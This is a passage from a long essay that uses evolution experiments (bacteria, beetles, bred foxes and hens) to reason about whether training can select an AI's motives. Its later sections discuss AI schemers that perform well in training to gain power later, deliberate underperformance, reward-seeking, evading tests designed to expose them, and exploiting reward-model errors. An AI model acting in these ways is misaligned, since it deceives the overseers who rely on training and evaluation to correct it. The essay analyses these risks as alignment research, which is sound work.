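The Idaho group still rejects Blount's conclusion about history. Minnich and Hovde (2025), in *Evolutionary poker lacks a full deck when modelling the LTEE Cit+ phenotype*, estimate the chance of the transporter change at 1 in 10⁵ and the chance of the mutation for succinate at about 1 in 10⁹. Multiplying them gives 1 in 10¹⁴, and they say that about 10¹⁴ cells had lived in Lenski's flasks by generation 33,000. On this account, chance would produce about one success without special preparation.

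The agreement between the two numbers is weak evidence, because both are rough and the multiplication leaves out competition between the first mutation and others, which Leon and colleagues found to be decisive at several stages. A constant chance per cell also doesn't explain why Blount's later samples did better than his early ones. Minnich and Hovde add that if Lenski had chosen K-12, all twelve flasks would probably have evolved the ability quickly. That may be true, but their cultures with a little glucose went a week between transfers, so they haven't shown it for daily transfers.

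The two groups agree on more than their tone suggests. Both find changes to the same two transport systems, and both find that the outcome depends heavily on the strain and the feeding schedule. Minnich and Hovde consider their most significant finding to be that strong and weak selection led to equivalent solutions. If they are right, a stronger filter changed how soon citrate use evolved but left the solution much the same. Either way, someone who knew only that citrate use would be a great advantage could not have predicted whether it would take a month or fifteen years to evolve.

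The experiment is still running. Barrick Lab's *80,000 Generations* announced that milestone while the bacteria were at the University of Texas, and noted that past contamination had left the citrate population 2,500 generations behind the others. Michigan State University (2025) reports that the cultures reached 82,000 generations in Texas before returning to Michigan. Barrick (2025), who kept them in Texas, described in *Return of the coli* how the team revived them and restarted the count in Michigan. Minnich and Hovde, writing in early 2025, reported no new citrate users in the other eleven populations. Leon and colleagues suggest that more time may not help, because all twelve populations acquired mutations in a gene called *nadR*. These mutations improved growth on glucose and may also have made the first step towards using citrate harmful.

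### Foxes that spare rabbits

Klurl used foxes and rabbits as an example of a bad prediction about evolution. If foxes eat too many rabbits, both populations collapse, so foxes as a group would do better to hold back. Trapaucius immediately predicted that they would evolve this restraint. Some biologists once reasoned similarly. The zoologist V. C. Wynne-Edwards, in *Animal Dispersion in Relation to Social Behaviour* (1962), argued that many animals limit their own breeding to avoid exhausting their food, and that groups which did this had outlasted those which didn't. Biologists call this process group selection.

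But foxes also compete within the group, and the cubs of greedy foxes eat the rabbits that restrained foxes spare. If half the foxes start out restrained, and each leaves 5% fewer cubs than a greedy fox from the same group, the restrained foxes' share will fall to about 7% after 50 generations.

Groups with more restrained foxes may still send out more offspring to found new groups. Whether this is enough depends on how the two types are distributed. Let F be the fraction of the genetic variation in restraint that lies between groups, with the rest inside them. Let c be what restraint costs a fox relative to others in its group, and let B be how much more an entirely restrained group contributes to the next generation than an entirely greedy one. If these effects simply add up, an equation that the geneticist George Price developed in the early 1970s implies that restraint spreads when

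F × B > (1 − F) × c

If restraint carries a 5% disadvantage within each group, and 5% of the variation lies between groups, B has to exceed 95%. A restrained group would then have to contribute almost twice as much as a greedy one. If half the variation lay between groups, B would only have to exceed 5%. Foxes wander and interbreed, which keeps F low, so group selection for restraint is usually a weak filter that works against a stronger one.

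So Klurl is right that restraint is unlikely among foxes, but the same formula shows when to expect it. In *Local migration promotes competitive restraint in a host–pathogen "tragedy of the commons"*, Kerr, Neuhauser and colleagues (2006) studied viruses that prey on bacteria, spread over plates of small wells. Restrained viruses prospered when viruses could move only to nearby wells, but greedy ones did better when they could move anywhere. Limited movement kept the descendants of restrained viruses together, while greedy viruses ran out of bacteria nearby.

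### What Wade's beetles did

Michael Wade tested group selection on flour beetles in the 1970s and reported the results in *Group selection among laboratory populations of Tribolium* (1976) and, at greater length, in *An experimental study of group selection* (1977). Each treatment had 48 colonies, each founded with 16 adults. After 37 days Wade counted the adults. In one treatment he founded the next 48 colonies from the smallest colonies, and in another from the largest. In a control treatment, every colony supplied the founders of one new colony, so selection acted among individuals but not among groups.

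Group selection made the treatments diverge within three or four generations, and at times the selected colonies differed in size from the controls by more than 200%. A colony can't be more than 100% smaller than another, so the most extreme differences must have come from selection for large colonies. Meanwhile, the control colonies shrank from more than 200 adults to about 50 over nine generations, evidently because selection among individuals was reducing colony size by itself.

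Wade then examined how the colonies differed and found changes in fertility, development time, body weight and rates of cannibalism, which he considered partly responsible for the differences in the number of adults. A colony can have few adults because the females lay few eggs, because the young mature slowly, or because beetles eat the young. Wade selected colonies by their number of adults, so a colony could pass the filter for any of these reasons. Flour beetles already ate eggs and pupae before he began, so an increase in this existing behaviour was enough to reduce the number of adults.

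In *The Tragedy of Group Selectionism* (2007), Yudkowsky says that Wade's adult insects evolved to eat eggs and larvae, especially female larvae, rather than restraining their breeding and living in harmony. Wade's summary of the 1976 paper lists four changes, with fertility first and cannibalism among the others, and doesn't mention a preference for eating females. Yudkowsky's 2025 dialogue is closer to that summary. In it, Klurl says that selection somewhat suppressed fertility in some groups and that cannibalism was another result.

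Both versions omit the colonies that Wade selected for large numbers. Those colonies are the better test of group selection because it had to overcome selection among individuals, and it did. The colonies selected for small numbers are a weaker test because both kinds of selection pushed in the same direction. However, they support Yudkowsky's other claim, that a filter for a result may produce it by a method nobody had in mind. Peaceful restraint is only one possible cause of a small population, and someone who expected it had confused that cause with the result.

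Breeders can sometimes exclude the unpleasant methods by measuring more than one thing. William Muir (1996), in *Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages*, bred hens for crowded cages, where pecking often kills. He housed hens with the same father together and kept or rejected each family as a group, according to how long the hens lived and how many eggs they laid. Annual mortality fell from 68% in the second generation to 8.8% in the fourth, about the same as for unselected hens that lived alone. Families whose hens killed each other would do badly on these measures, whereas cannibalism can produce a small colony of beetles. Housing hens with the same father together also placed much of the genetic variation between groups, where Price's equation requires it.

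### Foxes bred for tameness

The best-known case of strong selection on behaviour began in 1959, when the Soviet geneticist Dmitri Belyaev started breeding silver foxes for tameness in Siberia. His colleague Lyudmila Trut described the work in *Early Canid Domestication* (1999). The founding foxes were 30 males and 100 females, most from a fur farm in Estonia. An experimenter tested each pup monthly from the age of one month to six or seven months, offering it food by hand while trying to stroke it. The breeders gave the foxes no training and little contact with people, so that differences in the test would come mainly from their genes.

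The breeders usually let no more than 4% or 5% of the males and about 20% of the females reproduce. By the sixth generation, some pups were so friendly that the scientists added an "elite" category for those that whimpered for attention and sniffed and licked people as dogs do. Elite pups made up 18% of the tenth generation and 35% of the twentieth. When Trut wrote her article, after 30 to 35 generations, the share was 70% to 80%.

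This filter is strong and selects for exactly the trait the breeders wanted, but the population changed more slowly than the selection figures might suggest. A filter that passes one male in 20 can supply up to 4.3 bits, but between the tenth generation and the twentieth, the odds of an elite pup rose by a factor of only about 2.5, or 1.3 bits in ten generations. One reason is that parents pass on only part of what the test measures. Trut estimated that genes accounted for about 35% of the variation in how the foxes reacted to people. On a standard breeder's calculation, if the chosen parents score 10 points above average, their pups will score about 3.5 points above it. The gains still accumulated because the breeders repeated the selection every year, and each generation built on the last.

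In *The History of Farm Foxes Undermines the Animal Domestication Syndrome* (2019), Lord, Larson and colleagues questioned what people had concluded from Belyaev's foxes. They traced the animals' ancestry through the fur trade to farms in eastern Canada, which had bred foxes since the late nineteenth century. Belyaev's foxes were therefore many generations removed from the wild when he began his Siberian experiment. Canadian farmers had kept the foxes that would live and breed in cages, and some of those foxes were friendly to people decades before Belyaev began.

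Trut acknowledged in her 1999 article that the founders came from fur farms and were already tamer than wild foxes. In a later review, her group reported that about 10% of farm foxes had only a weak fear or aggression response. Popular accounts often leave this out, but it changes the prior a great deal. If one fox in ten is fairly calm at the start, the breeders don't have to wait for a rare mutation, as Lenski did with his bacteria. They can start by selecting the calm foxes and combining their genes through breeding.

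The criticism by Lord and colleagues is stronger against the claim that tameness brings certain physical features with it. Many people inferred this from Belyaev's foxes, which became famous for developing floppy ears, curled tails and white patches although the breeders selected only for behaviour. Lord and colleagues found that some of the Canadian foxes had white patches before Belyaev's selection began, so breeding for tameness can't have created the patches, although it may have made them more common. There is much better evidence that selection made the foxes tamer. Trut's colleagues bred another line of farm foxes for aggression, and those foxes became fiercer while the first line became friendlier. Both lines came from fur farms, so that background can't explain the difference between them.

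### Comparing the cases

The table sets the results side by side. Citrate has two rows because the Idaho group applied a different filter to Lenski's strain.

| Outcome | Prior | Filter | Rounds | Main competitors | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixation of one mutation with a 3% advantage, among a million cells | 1 in a million | About 16 bits in total | One occurrence | Every other cell's line | About 6% |
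| Citrate use with daily transfers | Very low; no cases among 8.4 trillion original cells | First step worth 1% to 2%, and sometimes harmful | More than 80,000 generations | Mutations for growth on glucose | 1 population in 12 |
| Weak citrate use with weekly transfers | Higher, since cells with extra gene copies could build up | Almost total once other food ran out | Up to nine weeks | Almost none | 6 flasks in 12 |
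| Small beetle colonies | High; control colonies shrank too | Only the smallest of 48 colonies bred | Nine generations | For restraint: slow development and cannibalism | Small colonies, by several methods |
| Elite tameness in foxes | Moderate; about 10% of farm foxes were fairly calm | 4% to 5% of males and 20% of females bred | 30 to 35 generations | Fearful, aggressive and indifferent foxes | 70% to 80% |

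The number of rounds of selection is by itself a poor guide to whether a favoured trait will emerge. Lenski's bacteria have had more than 2,000 times as many generations as the foxes, yet most of the populations still lack the favoured ability to use citrate. The fox breeders started with calm animals, tested every pup for the trait they wanted, and let only the best breed. In Lenski's flasks, the first step towards citrate use brought so little benefit that bacteria with better ways of using glucose repeatedly displaced those that had taken it.

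Trapaucius's prediction about fleshlings most resembles the hope for restrained beetles. Wade's selection by number of adults favoured restraint and cannibalism alike, just as the cliffs favoured korrigible and loving children alike.

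## Does the argument prove too much?

Most successes are a small fraction of the possible outcomes. Few of the ways to arrange steel and rubber make a car, and few of the possible answers to an addition problem are correct, yet factories make cars and children learn to add. If a large number of alternatives were enough to make an outcome unlikely, we would expect neither. An argument proves too much when the same reasoning would also establish something known to be false. Trapaucius repeatedly makes this complaint about Klurl's argument, and critics of similar arguments about AI have made it with better examples.

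### The ship and the car

Trapaucius's best example is the ship he and Klurl are sitting in. Most ways to arrange its atoms in the same space would produce an expanding cloud of gas. He asks why Klurl's logic doesn't therefore prove that they are both about to die.

Klurl replies that the ship would almost certainly fly apart if nothing held its atoms in place, as in a universe where each electron's charge and each proton's mass changed wildly from moment to moment. In this universe, the stability of matter is a strong enough filter to prevent that. The number of possible gas clouds determines only how strong the filter has to be. Machines know it is that strong because they have watched matter hold together over many turns of the galaxy.

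Trapaucius objects that Klurl can explain away any counterexample by saying that "some sort of 'filter' is involved". The objection would be fair if Klurl inferred each filter only from the success he was trying to explain. But physicists can measure the forces between atoms without knowing whether any ship has survived, and a fox breeder can report what share of the foxes he allowed to breed.

Counting arguments infer that a kind of outcome is likely because there are more outcomes of that kind. In *Scheming AIs* (2023), Joe Carlsmith warns about a weakness in such arguments, using an example he first heard from Ben Garfinkel. The example argues that building a car must be very difficult because most arrangements of car parts aren't a car, which leaves out how much selection the builders apply. Carlsmith had in mind the counting argument that training will tend to produce schemers, AI systems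 that behave well in training in order to gain power later for some other goal, because so many different goals would give a system a reason to scheme.

He illustrates the point with invented numbers. Training changes a neural network's parameters, the numbers that determine how it responds to each input, in many small steps that reduce its errors. Suppose that unwanted goals outnumber wanted ones by 2¹⁰⁰ to 1, and that each step can halve the possibilities. Then 100 such halvings would cancel the disadvantage, and training a very large network may take more than a million steps. But the halvings must eliminate unwanted goals and leave the wanted ones. If systems with wanted and unwanted goals do equally well in training, a million steps may leave the odds at 2¹⁰⁰ to 1, just as adding rivers to cliffs leaves the odds between korrigible and loving children unchanged.

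### A parody about memorising

Neural networks are the hardest case for Klurl, because it isn't obvious where a strong filter could come from. In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024), Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope answered the argument about schemers with a parody that has the same structure but a false conclusion. Below, a network's function means the complete table of its outputs for all possible inputs.

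1. To do well on new data, a network must compute a fairly specific function.
2. A network that only memorises its training data can do almost anything on new data.
3. So there are more networks that memorise than networks that generalise.
4. So training will probably produce a network that memorises.

Belrose and Pope apply this to an experiment in which networks learned to add numbers of up to four digits. There are 100 million pairs of such numbers and 19,999 possible sums, so the number of possible functions is 19,999 to the power 100 million. Listing the outputs of one function takes about 1.4 billion bits. The 992 solved problems in the training data determine about 14,000 of those bits.

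If every function that fits the 992 examples is equally likely, the network has a 1 in 19,999 chance of answering any new problem correctly. Its chance of getting more than half of the new problems right is roughly 1 in 10 to the power 185 million. Yet the trained networks do generalise to new problems. The parody also implies that larger networks should do worse on new data, because they can compute more functions, but larger networks usually do better.

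Many specialists once found this reasoning persuasive. Before the rise of deep learning, they commonly assumed that a model with more parameters than training examples would overfit, meaning it would fit those examples but fail on new ones.

Networks can compute the bad functions, so the problem can't be solved by ruling those functions out. Tom Goldstein and colleagues showed this by training networks with an extra reward for failing on a separate set of examples. These "poisoned" networks classified nearly all of their training examples correctly but scored below 53% on new ones, where guessing would score 50%. A normally trained network scored 98.5%. The poisoned networks' parameters were often close to those of the normally trained one. They pass the filter, but ordinary training almost never produces them.

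Belrose and Pope conclude that both counting arguments misuse the principle of indifference, and the addition example certainly does. As with the ravens, equal weights make learning impossible, so anything that learns must have started with unequal weights.

### Counting programs instead of functions

Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, replied in the comments that the parody counts the wrong things. He considers two programs that fit the training data. One encodes a general rule in n bits and stops. The other uses 2n bits to reproduce the training data and m more to specify what it does with new inputs. There are 2ᵐ ways to fill in those m bits, each giving a different function, whereas the general rule gives only one. Someone who counts functions will therefore expect memorisation.

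Hubinger corrects this by writing all the programs as strings of the same length. The general rule then has n + m unused bits at the end. They don't affect what the program does, so every way of filling them in counts towards the general rule. The table shows the result for strings of 40 bits when n is 10 and m is 20.

| Program | Bits it needs | Bits left free | Strings of 40 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
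| The general rule | 10 | 30 | about 1 billion |
| Memorising, with any behaviour on new inputs | 20 | 20 | about 1 million |
| Memorising, with one particular behaviour on new inputs | 40 | 0 | 1 |

Counting functions favours memorising by about a million to one, while counting strings favours the general rule by 1,024 to one. For addition, counting strings would favour the general rule far more strongly. A program that lists 992 unrelated answers needs about 14,000 bits for the answers alone. If a program that adds takes 1,000 bits, it gets about 2¹³⁰⁰⁰ times the weight of all the memorising programs combined.

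Hubinger therefore thinks that a proper count predicts generalisation, and that the parody's failure is no evidence against counting arguments in general. He even sees networks' success at finding short, general solutions as a reason to worry about scheming, since scheming might be a short solution too.

This count amounts to the universal prior, which strongly favours short programs. Belrose and Hubinger disagreed about whether such a prior can be called indifferent, though Belrose acknowledged that this part of the dispute might be about terminology.

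Belrose also saw no reason why an argument about such programs should apply to neural networks, which is the more serious objection. Hubinger conceded that a preference for short programs is only a first approximation to a network's inductive bias, the tendency of a learning method to pick some solutions over others that fit the training data equally well. He said he would happily count parameter settings instead, but that nobody understood them well enough.

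By this point they agreed on more than at the start. Training begins from random parameters, so the natural measure is the distribution from which programmers draw them. Belrose accepts that measure but wouldn't call its use a counting argument. As with RNA sequences and shapes, many parameter settings compute the same function, and some functions have far more settings than others.

### Was it reasonable to expect memorising?

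In a comment on Belrose and Pope's post, Carlsmith accepted that his way of reasoning would have led him to give memorising a substantial probability. He thinks this was reasonable until the evidence came in, and compares it with guessing where someone had dinner.

Suppose we know only that Bob went to a restaurant on Saturday, in a city with 1,000 Chinese restaurants, 100 Mexican ones and one Indian one. Carlsmith's intuition is that the probability of Chinese food should be "hefty". Then we learn that the city also has 1,000 cinemas, 100 golf courses and one escape room, and that Bob spent an afternoon last week playing golf. Counting venues would have led us to guess a cinema, but Carlsmith doubts that this should change our guess about the restaurant much. Seeing Bob seek out Mexican food in another city full of Chinese restaurants would be different, because that would be evidence about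 his taste in food.

How much the golf should matter depends on how we think Bob chooses. Suppose we think it equally likely that he picks among venues at random and that he picks among types of venue at random. The chance of Chinese food is 91% in the first case and 33% in the second, so we start at 62%. The chance of golf is 9% in the first case and 33% in the second, so learning about the golf raises our credence in the second to 79% and lowers the chance of Chinese food to 46%. This is a larger drop than Carlsmith suggests, though 46% is still hefty. The calculation assumes that Bob chooses his dinner the same way he chooses his hobbies.

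The evidence from neural networks is much stronger than the evidence from one game of golf. Weighting all functions equally gave a probability of 1 in 10 to the power 185 million to something that happens routinely, so nobody can keep using those weights for networks. Carlsmith's looser argument doesn't rely on them. He says only that many goals would lead to scheming and that he knows of no strong reason why training would avoid it. He argues that a critic who wants to use the parody as evidence against scheming would have to name a property that training favours, and show that networks which generalise have it and schemers don't. Simplicity is the obvious candidate, but schemers might have that too.

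Belrose and Pope also parody appeals to simplicity. In their parody, a memorising network can do something very simple on new data, such as always giving the same answer, so a preference for simplicity should also produce memorising. Carlsmith replied that it doesn't seem simple to fit the training data and then switch to a different function. The bit counts for addition support him. Always giving the same answer takes very few bits to describe, but the network still needs about 14,000 bits for the 992 sums it memorised.

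Carlsmith also complained that critics of the principle of indifference offer nothing to replace it. Belrose and Pope say the principle works for dice and coins only because people design them to be fair. But nobody designs a town that way, and if we know only that one of its 1,000 inhabitants is a murderer, it is still tempting to give each of them a probability of about 1 in 1,000.

### What networks favour before training

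Measurements can settle part of this dispute. Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, compared two ways of getting a network that fits its training data. One is stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard training method, which repeatedly adjusts the parameters to reduce the network's errors. The other is to draw parameters at random many times and keep only the networks that fit. The networks kept this way follow a Bayesian posterior, with the starting distribution as the prior and the training data as the filter. Drawing networks directly until enough of them fit would take far too long, so the team used an approximation that becomes exact for infinitely wide networks.

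In the main experiment, networks learned to tell even handwritten digits from odd ones using 10,000 images, and the team recorded how the networks labelled 100 new images. There are 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) ways to label 100 images, and a network could give any of them and still fit the training data. Only about 1 in 10²⁵ of these has three errors or fewer.

Mingard and colleagues trained networks from a million random starts and drew a million samples from the approximate posterior. The trained networks mislabelled 1.88% of the new images on average, and the sampled ones 1.61%. The same few tens of labellings made up 90% of the probability under both methods, and the two methods' probabilities for each labelling typically agreed to within a factor of ten. The team found similar, though sometimes looser, agreement for other kinds of network, several variants of SGD, and other data, including film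 reviews and pictures of clothing.

All 10³⁰ labellings pass the filter, since the training data don't constrain the labels of the 100 new images. The strength of the filter between a good labelling and a bad one is therefore 1, or zero bits. In the random-drawing version, good labellings are the likely result entirely because of the prior, which favours them strongly enough to overcome odds of about 10²⁵ to 1. Trained networks behave almost the same way, so SGD seems to contribute little. One of the team, Ard Louis, also worked on the RNA studies, where selection likewise did little to change the weights that mutation had set.

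The experiments were small, with yes-or-no labels and at most 100 test items. Very improbable labellings are too rare to observe even by training a million networks, so Mingard and colleagues could only conjecture that their probabilities under SGD match the Bayesian calculation. They also found differences between the two that depend on details such as the choice of optimiser.

*Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (Scherlis and Belrose, 2025) describes how Chiang and colleagues carried out the guessing directly in 2022. Their "Guess & Check" method draws random parameters until a network fits the training data well enough. On the very simple tasks they tried, the resulting networks generalised about as well as networks trained by gradient descent. In 2024, Teney and colleagues found that networks with random parameters compute very simple functions,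 which would help explain this result.

Chiang and colleagues proposed the volume hypothesis, that training usually produces networks that generalise because they take up more of the space of possible parameters. Adam Scherlis and Nora Belrose, who had co-written the parody, set out to measure such volumes in larger networks. They start from a trained network and move its parameters in a random direction until its behaviour changes by a set amount. They repeat this in many directions to estimate the probability that random starting parameters would land in the surrounding region, where the network behaves almost the same. Such regions are much longer in some directions than in others, so a naive estimate is usually millions of orders of magnitude too low. They reduce the error by sampling the long directions more often.

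For Pythia 31M, a small language model, they estimate the probability at 1 in 10 to the power 360 million. They compare this to correctly guessing one particular atom in the observable universe 4.5 million times in a row. The probability corresponds to about 1.2 billion bits, or nearly 40 bits for each of the model's roughly 31 million parameters.

Pythia could be trained despite that number because gradient descent, like Dawkins's weasel program, builds on each improvement rather than guessing at random. The number also isn't the probability of getting a language model as good as Pythia, because a different random start would probably lead to a different region whose models have similar abilities. An engineer can predict that training will produce a usable language model but not what its parameters will be, just as the Constructors' customers can predict a pleasant space station but not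 where its tiles will go.

Scherlis and Belrose also compared a normal image classifier with a poisoned one. For much of training, the poisoned network had the larger region around it. Its region became the smaller one after about 30,000 steps, around the time its results on the poisoned examples and on other unseen images diverged sharply. The volume hypothesis predicts this final difference, but the comparison gives it only limited support because it covers just one bad network and one good one. The parody assumed that bad networks are more numerous, and many small regions could have a larger total volume than a few large ones. Mingard and colleagues' sampling takes these totals into account, but only for much simpler tasks.

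Scherlis and Belrose say that their results are broadly consistent with the volume hypothesis and that it is unclear how close their estimates are to the true volumes. They doubt the strongest version of the hypothesis, that training samples exactly from the Bayesian posterior. They suggest next measuring how many starting points lead to a given behaviour after training. This would give almost exactly the probability that training produces the behaviour, which neither side of the dispute about scheming has been able to calculate.

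### Where this leaves Klurl and Trapaucius

The objection refutes anyone who gives every possible outcome the same weight and infers from the number of outcomes that a particular kind is unlikely, but not Klurl, who wants to weight the possibilities instead of counting them. He can accept the success of neural networks without contradicting himself, because a very favourable prior can make success likely without a strong filter.

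He is more vulnerable when he claims that failure is the default without any filters. For the digit networks, removing the training data leaves random parameters, which already favour simple functions very heavily.

Part of what looks like a lucky prior in neural networks comes from an earlier filter. When a commenter asked why networks should generalise in the ways people want, Belrose answered that this was partly because people had designed the architectures to be good. Researchers tried many designs and kept those that did well on new data, so the filter selected for accuracy on tests that they could score.

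None of this makes korrigibility likely, because a strong bias towards reading digits correctly is not evidence of a bias towards giving one's iridium to a stranger.

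## Does training determine what an AI wants?

Yudkowsky said in his comment that he wrote the dialogue to counter the defence that training gives an AI a reason to have the intended motives and doesn't pick a mind at random. Both points are true, but they don't show how strongly training favours the intended motives over others that would earn the same reward.

The defence is stronger for today's language models than for fleshlings, because the models first learn to predict a huge amount of human writing. That could give human motives a high prior before anyone starts to reward good behaviour. In *If AIs are trained on human data*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares accept that such training makes AIs more likely to care about human concepts, but say that "this doesn't help much". They compare it to asking a million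 monkeys at typewriters for only the first act of *Hamlet*, with every typo changed to the nearest real word, instead of Shakespeare's collected works. The change makes the monkeys astronomically more likely to succeed, but they still have almost no chance.

The comparison doesn't suit language models well, because a model that memorised *Hamlet* during training can recite it. Training on human writing can therefore make an otherwise hopelessly unlikely result likely. It may or may not do the same for caring about people. Yudkowsky and Soares think it doesn't, because a system can learn what "love" and "kindness" mean in order to predict text, yet not aim at either. They expect an advanced AI's aims to come from complex, tangled internal machinery. They cite as a sign of this that today's AIs seem to put effort into keeping psychotic people psychotic.

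The commenter who thought Trapaucius a poor stand-in for people who trust Claude took the opposite view, that training could aim at following instructions because it is a natural abstraction. A natural abstraction is a concept that many different learners would arrive at because it summarises so much of what they observe. The commenter also used Klurl's remark about gravity to argue against him. General relativity has replaced Newton's law, which isn't exactly right, yet the planets don't fly off into space and the law was good enough for landing on the Moon. Claude's grasp of instructions might likewise be good enough without being exact. The commenter called the analogy facile and admitted that the hope might be "totally delusional", but asked why it would be.

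### Reward as a filter

For one common training method, there is an exact formula that combines the prior with the filter. The method is reinforcement learning. A model produces answers, a scoring system gives each one a reward, and training makes the high-scoring answers more probable. Reward alone would push the model towards giving its single best-scoring answer every time, so developers usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Training then tries to maximise

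average reward − β × divergence from the starting model

The divergence is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence: the logarithm of an answer's new probability over its old one, averaged over the new model's answers. The number β sets the price of moving away. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, explain that the best possible model under this objective is a Bayesian posterior, with the starting model as the prior:

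new probability of an answer = starting probability × exp(reward/β) ÷ Z

Here Z is the sum of starting probability × exp(reward/β) over every possible answer. The formula is the general one for the posterior, with exp(reward/β) in place of the pass rate. Unlike a pass rate, exp(reward/β) can exceed 1, but only the ratios between answers affect the result.

*Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) includes a short proof. Call the distribution in the formula the posterior. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives reward = β × log(posterior probability/starting probability) + β × log Z. If we substitute this into the objective, the starting probabilities cancel and leave

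β × log Z − β × divergence from the posterior

Training can't change the first term. The divergence is zero when the model matches the posterior and positive otherwise, so the objective is highest when they match.

The filter strength between two answers is therefore exp(difference in reward/β), or about 1.44 times the difference divided by β when measured in bits. Suppose a behaviour starts with a probability of one in a million and earns a reward 1 higher than every alternative.

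| β | Filter strength | Bits | Probability at the optimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 148 | 7.2 | 0.015% |
| 0.1 | 22,000 | 14.4 | 2.2% |
| 0.072 | 1.1 million | 20.0 | 52% |
| 0.05 | 485 million | 28.9 | 99.8% |

Training rewards the behaviour by the same amount in every row, but halving β from 0.1 to 0.05 squares the filter strength and turns an improbable behaviour into a nearly certain one. Someone who knows only that training rewards the behaviour can't tell which row applies.

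If two answers earn the same reward, their relative odds stay the same as before training, whatever β is. Korbak and colleagues describe a simple case in which developers want a chatbot that never swears. The ideal result gives every answer with a swear word a probability of zero and leaves all the others in their original proportions. Such a filter can stop all swearing without affecting whether the chatbot tells the truth.

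The formula describes the optimum, which training may not reach. If a model initially shows a behaviour in one in a million answers, there is about a 90% chance that the behaviour never appears in 100,000 answers, in which case training can't reward it. Similarly, selection would have favoured the rare RNA shapes if they had turned up. Developers can also stop training early to limit the model's divergence from the starting model. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) notes that in practice an explicit penalty often makes little difference compared with stopping at a chosen distance from the starting model.

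The reward may also favour the wrong answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the reward comes from a model trained on people's judgements of which answer is better. Korbak and colleagues cite two projects in which the judges agreed with one another only 68% and 72% of the time, and they warn that the AI being trained can learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes.

### The price of a hundred bits

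Carlsmith's argument about scheming concerns goals rather than answers. It applies to an AI system that knows it is in training and has a goal about what happens after the current task. Doing well in training protects that goal from modification and may bring the system power later. Carlsmith argues that such a system would earn about as much reward as one with the intended goal, and that there are far more goals of this kind than intended ones.

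Carlsmith calls this a "hazy" counting argument because he doesn't set his credence in proportion to any count. His own name shows how strong evidence can overcome such a count. Very few people are called Joseph Carlsmith, so a stranger is very unlikely to have that name. But if the stranger says he is Joseph Carlsmith, one should believe him, because people with other names almost never say so. Similarly, if there were 2¹⁰⁰ unwanted goals for every wanted one, as in his example, training might easily supply the 100 bits needed to offset that ratio.

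By the formula, with β at 0.05, a filter of 100 bits needs a reward difference of about 3.5. If the only disadvantage of scheming were a little extra thinking that lowered the reward by 0.01, the filter would supply 0.3 bits. Training for longer at the same β wouldn't help much, since it would only bring the model closer to the same optimum. But if developers repeated the whole procedure, each time using the last model as the new starting point, the bits would add up, reaching 100 after about 350 rounds. So even a slight disadvantage can be decisive, provided that it is real and the selection is repeated enough times.

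Carlsmith suggests several ways a schemer's goals and reasoning might put it at a disadvantage in training. Before a system understands that it is in training, a long-term goal brings it no benefit and lowers its reward whenever the goal distracts it from the task. Developers can add situations designed to trigger such distractions. Later, a schemer has to spend effort working out why to behave well and watching for chances to stop. A schemer that deliberately does badly at some tasks loses reward directly. Carlsmith is therefore more hopeful about training that leaves little room for wasted effort, and more worried about training in which an AI acquires a schemer's goal early and gets stuck with it.

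Scheming may also be a bad plan. Training might keep changing the system's goal no matter how well it behaves, or its chances of gaining power might be too low to justify waiting. Carlsmith finds schemers' goals alarmingly common among possible goals, but he feels that scheming is a rather specific explanation for why any given system performs well. He puts the probability of scheming at about 25% for a system that is somewhat better than humans, pursues goals coherently, understands its situation and has gone through standard training on long, varied, real-world tasks. He says he is "just pulling a number from my gut".

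### Different motives, same behaviour

A system's motives affect its reward only through its behaviour. Suppose the starting model is a mixture of characters, each with its own motive and prior. Training multiplies each character's weight by the average of exp(reward/β) over the answers that character would give. Two characters who would give the same answers throughout training get the same factor, so no value of β can change the ratio of their weights. The intended motive's probability therefore has the usual ceiling when competing characters get the same factor.

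In December 2025 the AI safety researchers Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris proposed the behavioral selection model, a method for working out which motives training would strengthen. They treat an AI's decisions as the result of many cognitive patterns, which are computations inside the AI that affect its actions. A motive is a pattern that promotes actions because they are predicted to bring about a particular result. A pattern is fit if the actions it causes lead to it keeping its influence when the AI is used after training.

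Mallen and Shlegeris use the example of a coding agent whose reward is the number of tests its code passes plus a score from another model. Reward in training gives the patterns behind the rewarded actions more influence later, and that influence has further effects, such as long-term power. They draw this chain as a diagram, ask which motives would lead to the most influence, and find three families of motives.

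Fitness-seekers want influence itself or one of its immediate causes, such as reward. Schemers want something influence can help bring about, such as long-term power or a world full of paperclips, so they seek influence as a means. Kludges, the remaining family, are bundles of narrower motives that together produce high reward. For example, a coding agent might want to pass tests, get a high score from the scoring model and close its brackets, without any view about its own future.

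All three can produce the same behaviour in training but different behaviour in other situations. Developers can create one such situation by truthfully offering an AI high reward for doing something harmful.

| Motive | What it seeks | Response to reward for a harmful act | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeker, a kind of fitness-seeker | High reward | Accepts | Probably goes on doing what training would reward |
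| Influence-seeker, also a fitness-seeker | Continued influence on the AI's behaviour | Declines, to avoid exposure | Probably goes on behaving in ways that keep it in use |
| Schemer | A result that needs later influence | Probably declines, to avoid exposure | Seeks long-term power |
| Kludge | A bundle of narrower results | Depends on the bundle | Depends on the bundle |

The intended motive is missing from the table because it is often less fit. If a test contains an error, an agent that tries to write correct code will fail it, while an agent that only wants to pass will not. Mallen and Shlegeris still leave open the possibility that training produces the intended motive. They compare their model with Bayesian inference and say that predictions should follow the posterior, which depends on priors as well as fitness. They list several things that affect the prior, including a preference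 for simple motives, the large number of goals that lead to scheming, the time a schemer's extra reasoning takes, and the human writing the AI first learned from. Developers may also have made the intended motive very salient, for example by describing it to the AI.

Suppose, for illustration, that the intended motive starts out ten times as probable as reward-seeking but earns 0.05 less reward because of faulty tests. Under light training, with β at 0.1, its probability against reward-seeking falls only from 91% to 86%. Under heavier training, with β at 0.01, it falls to 6%, so the same flaw in the reward can decide the result.

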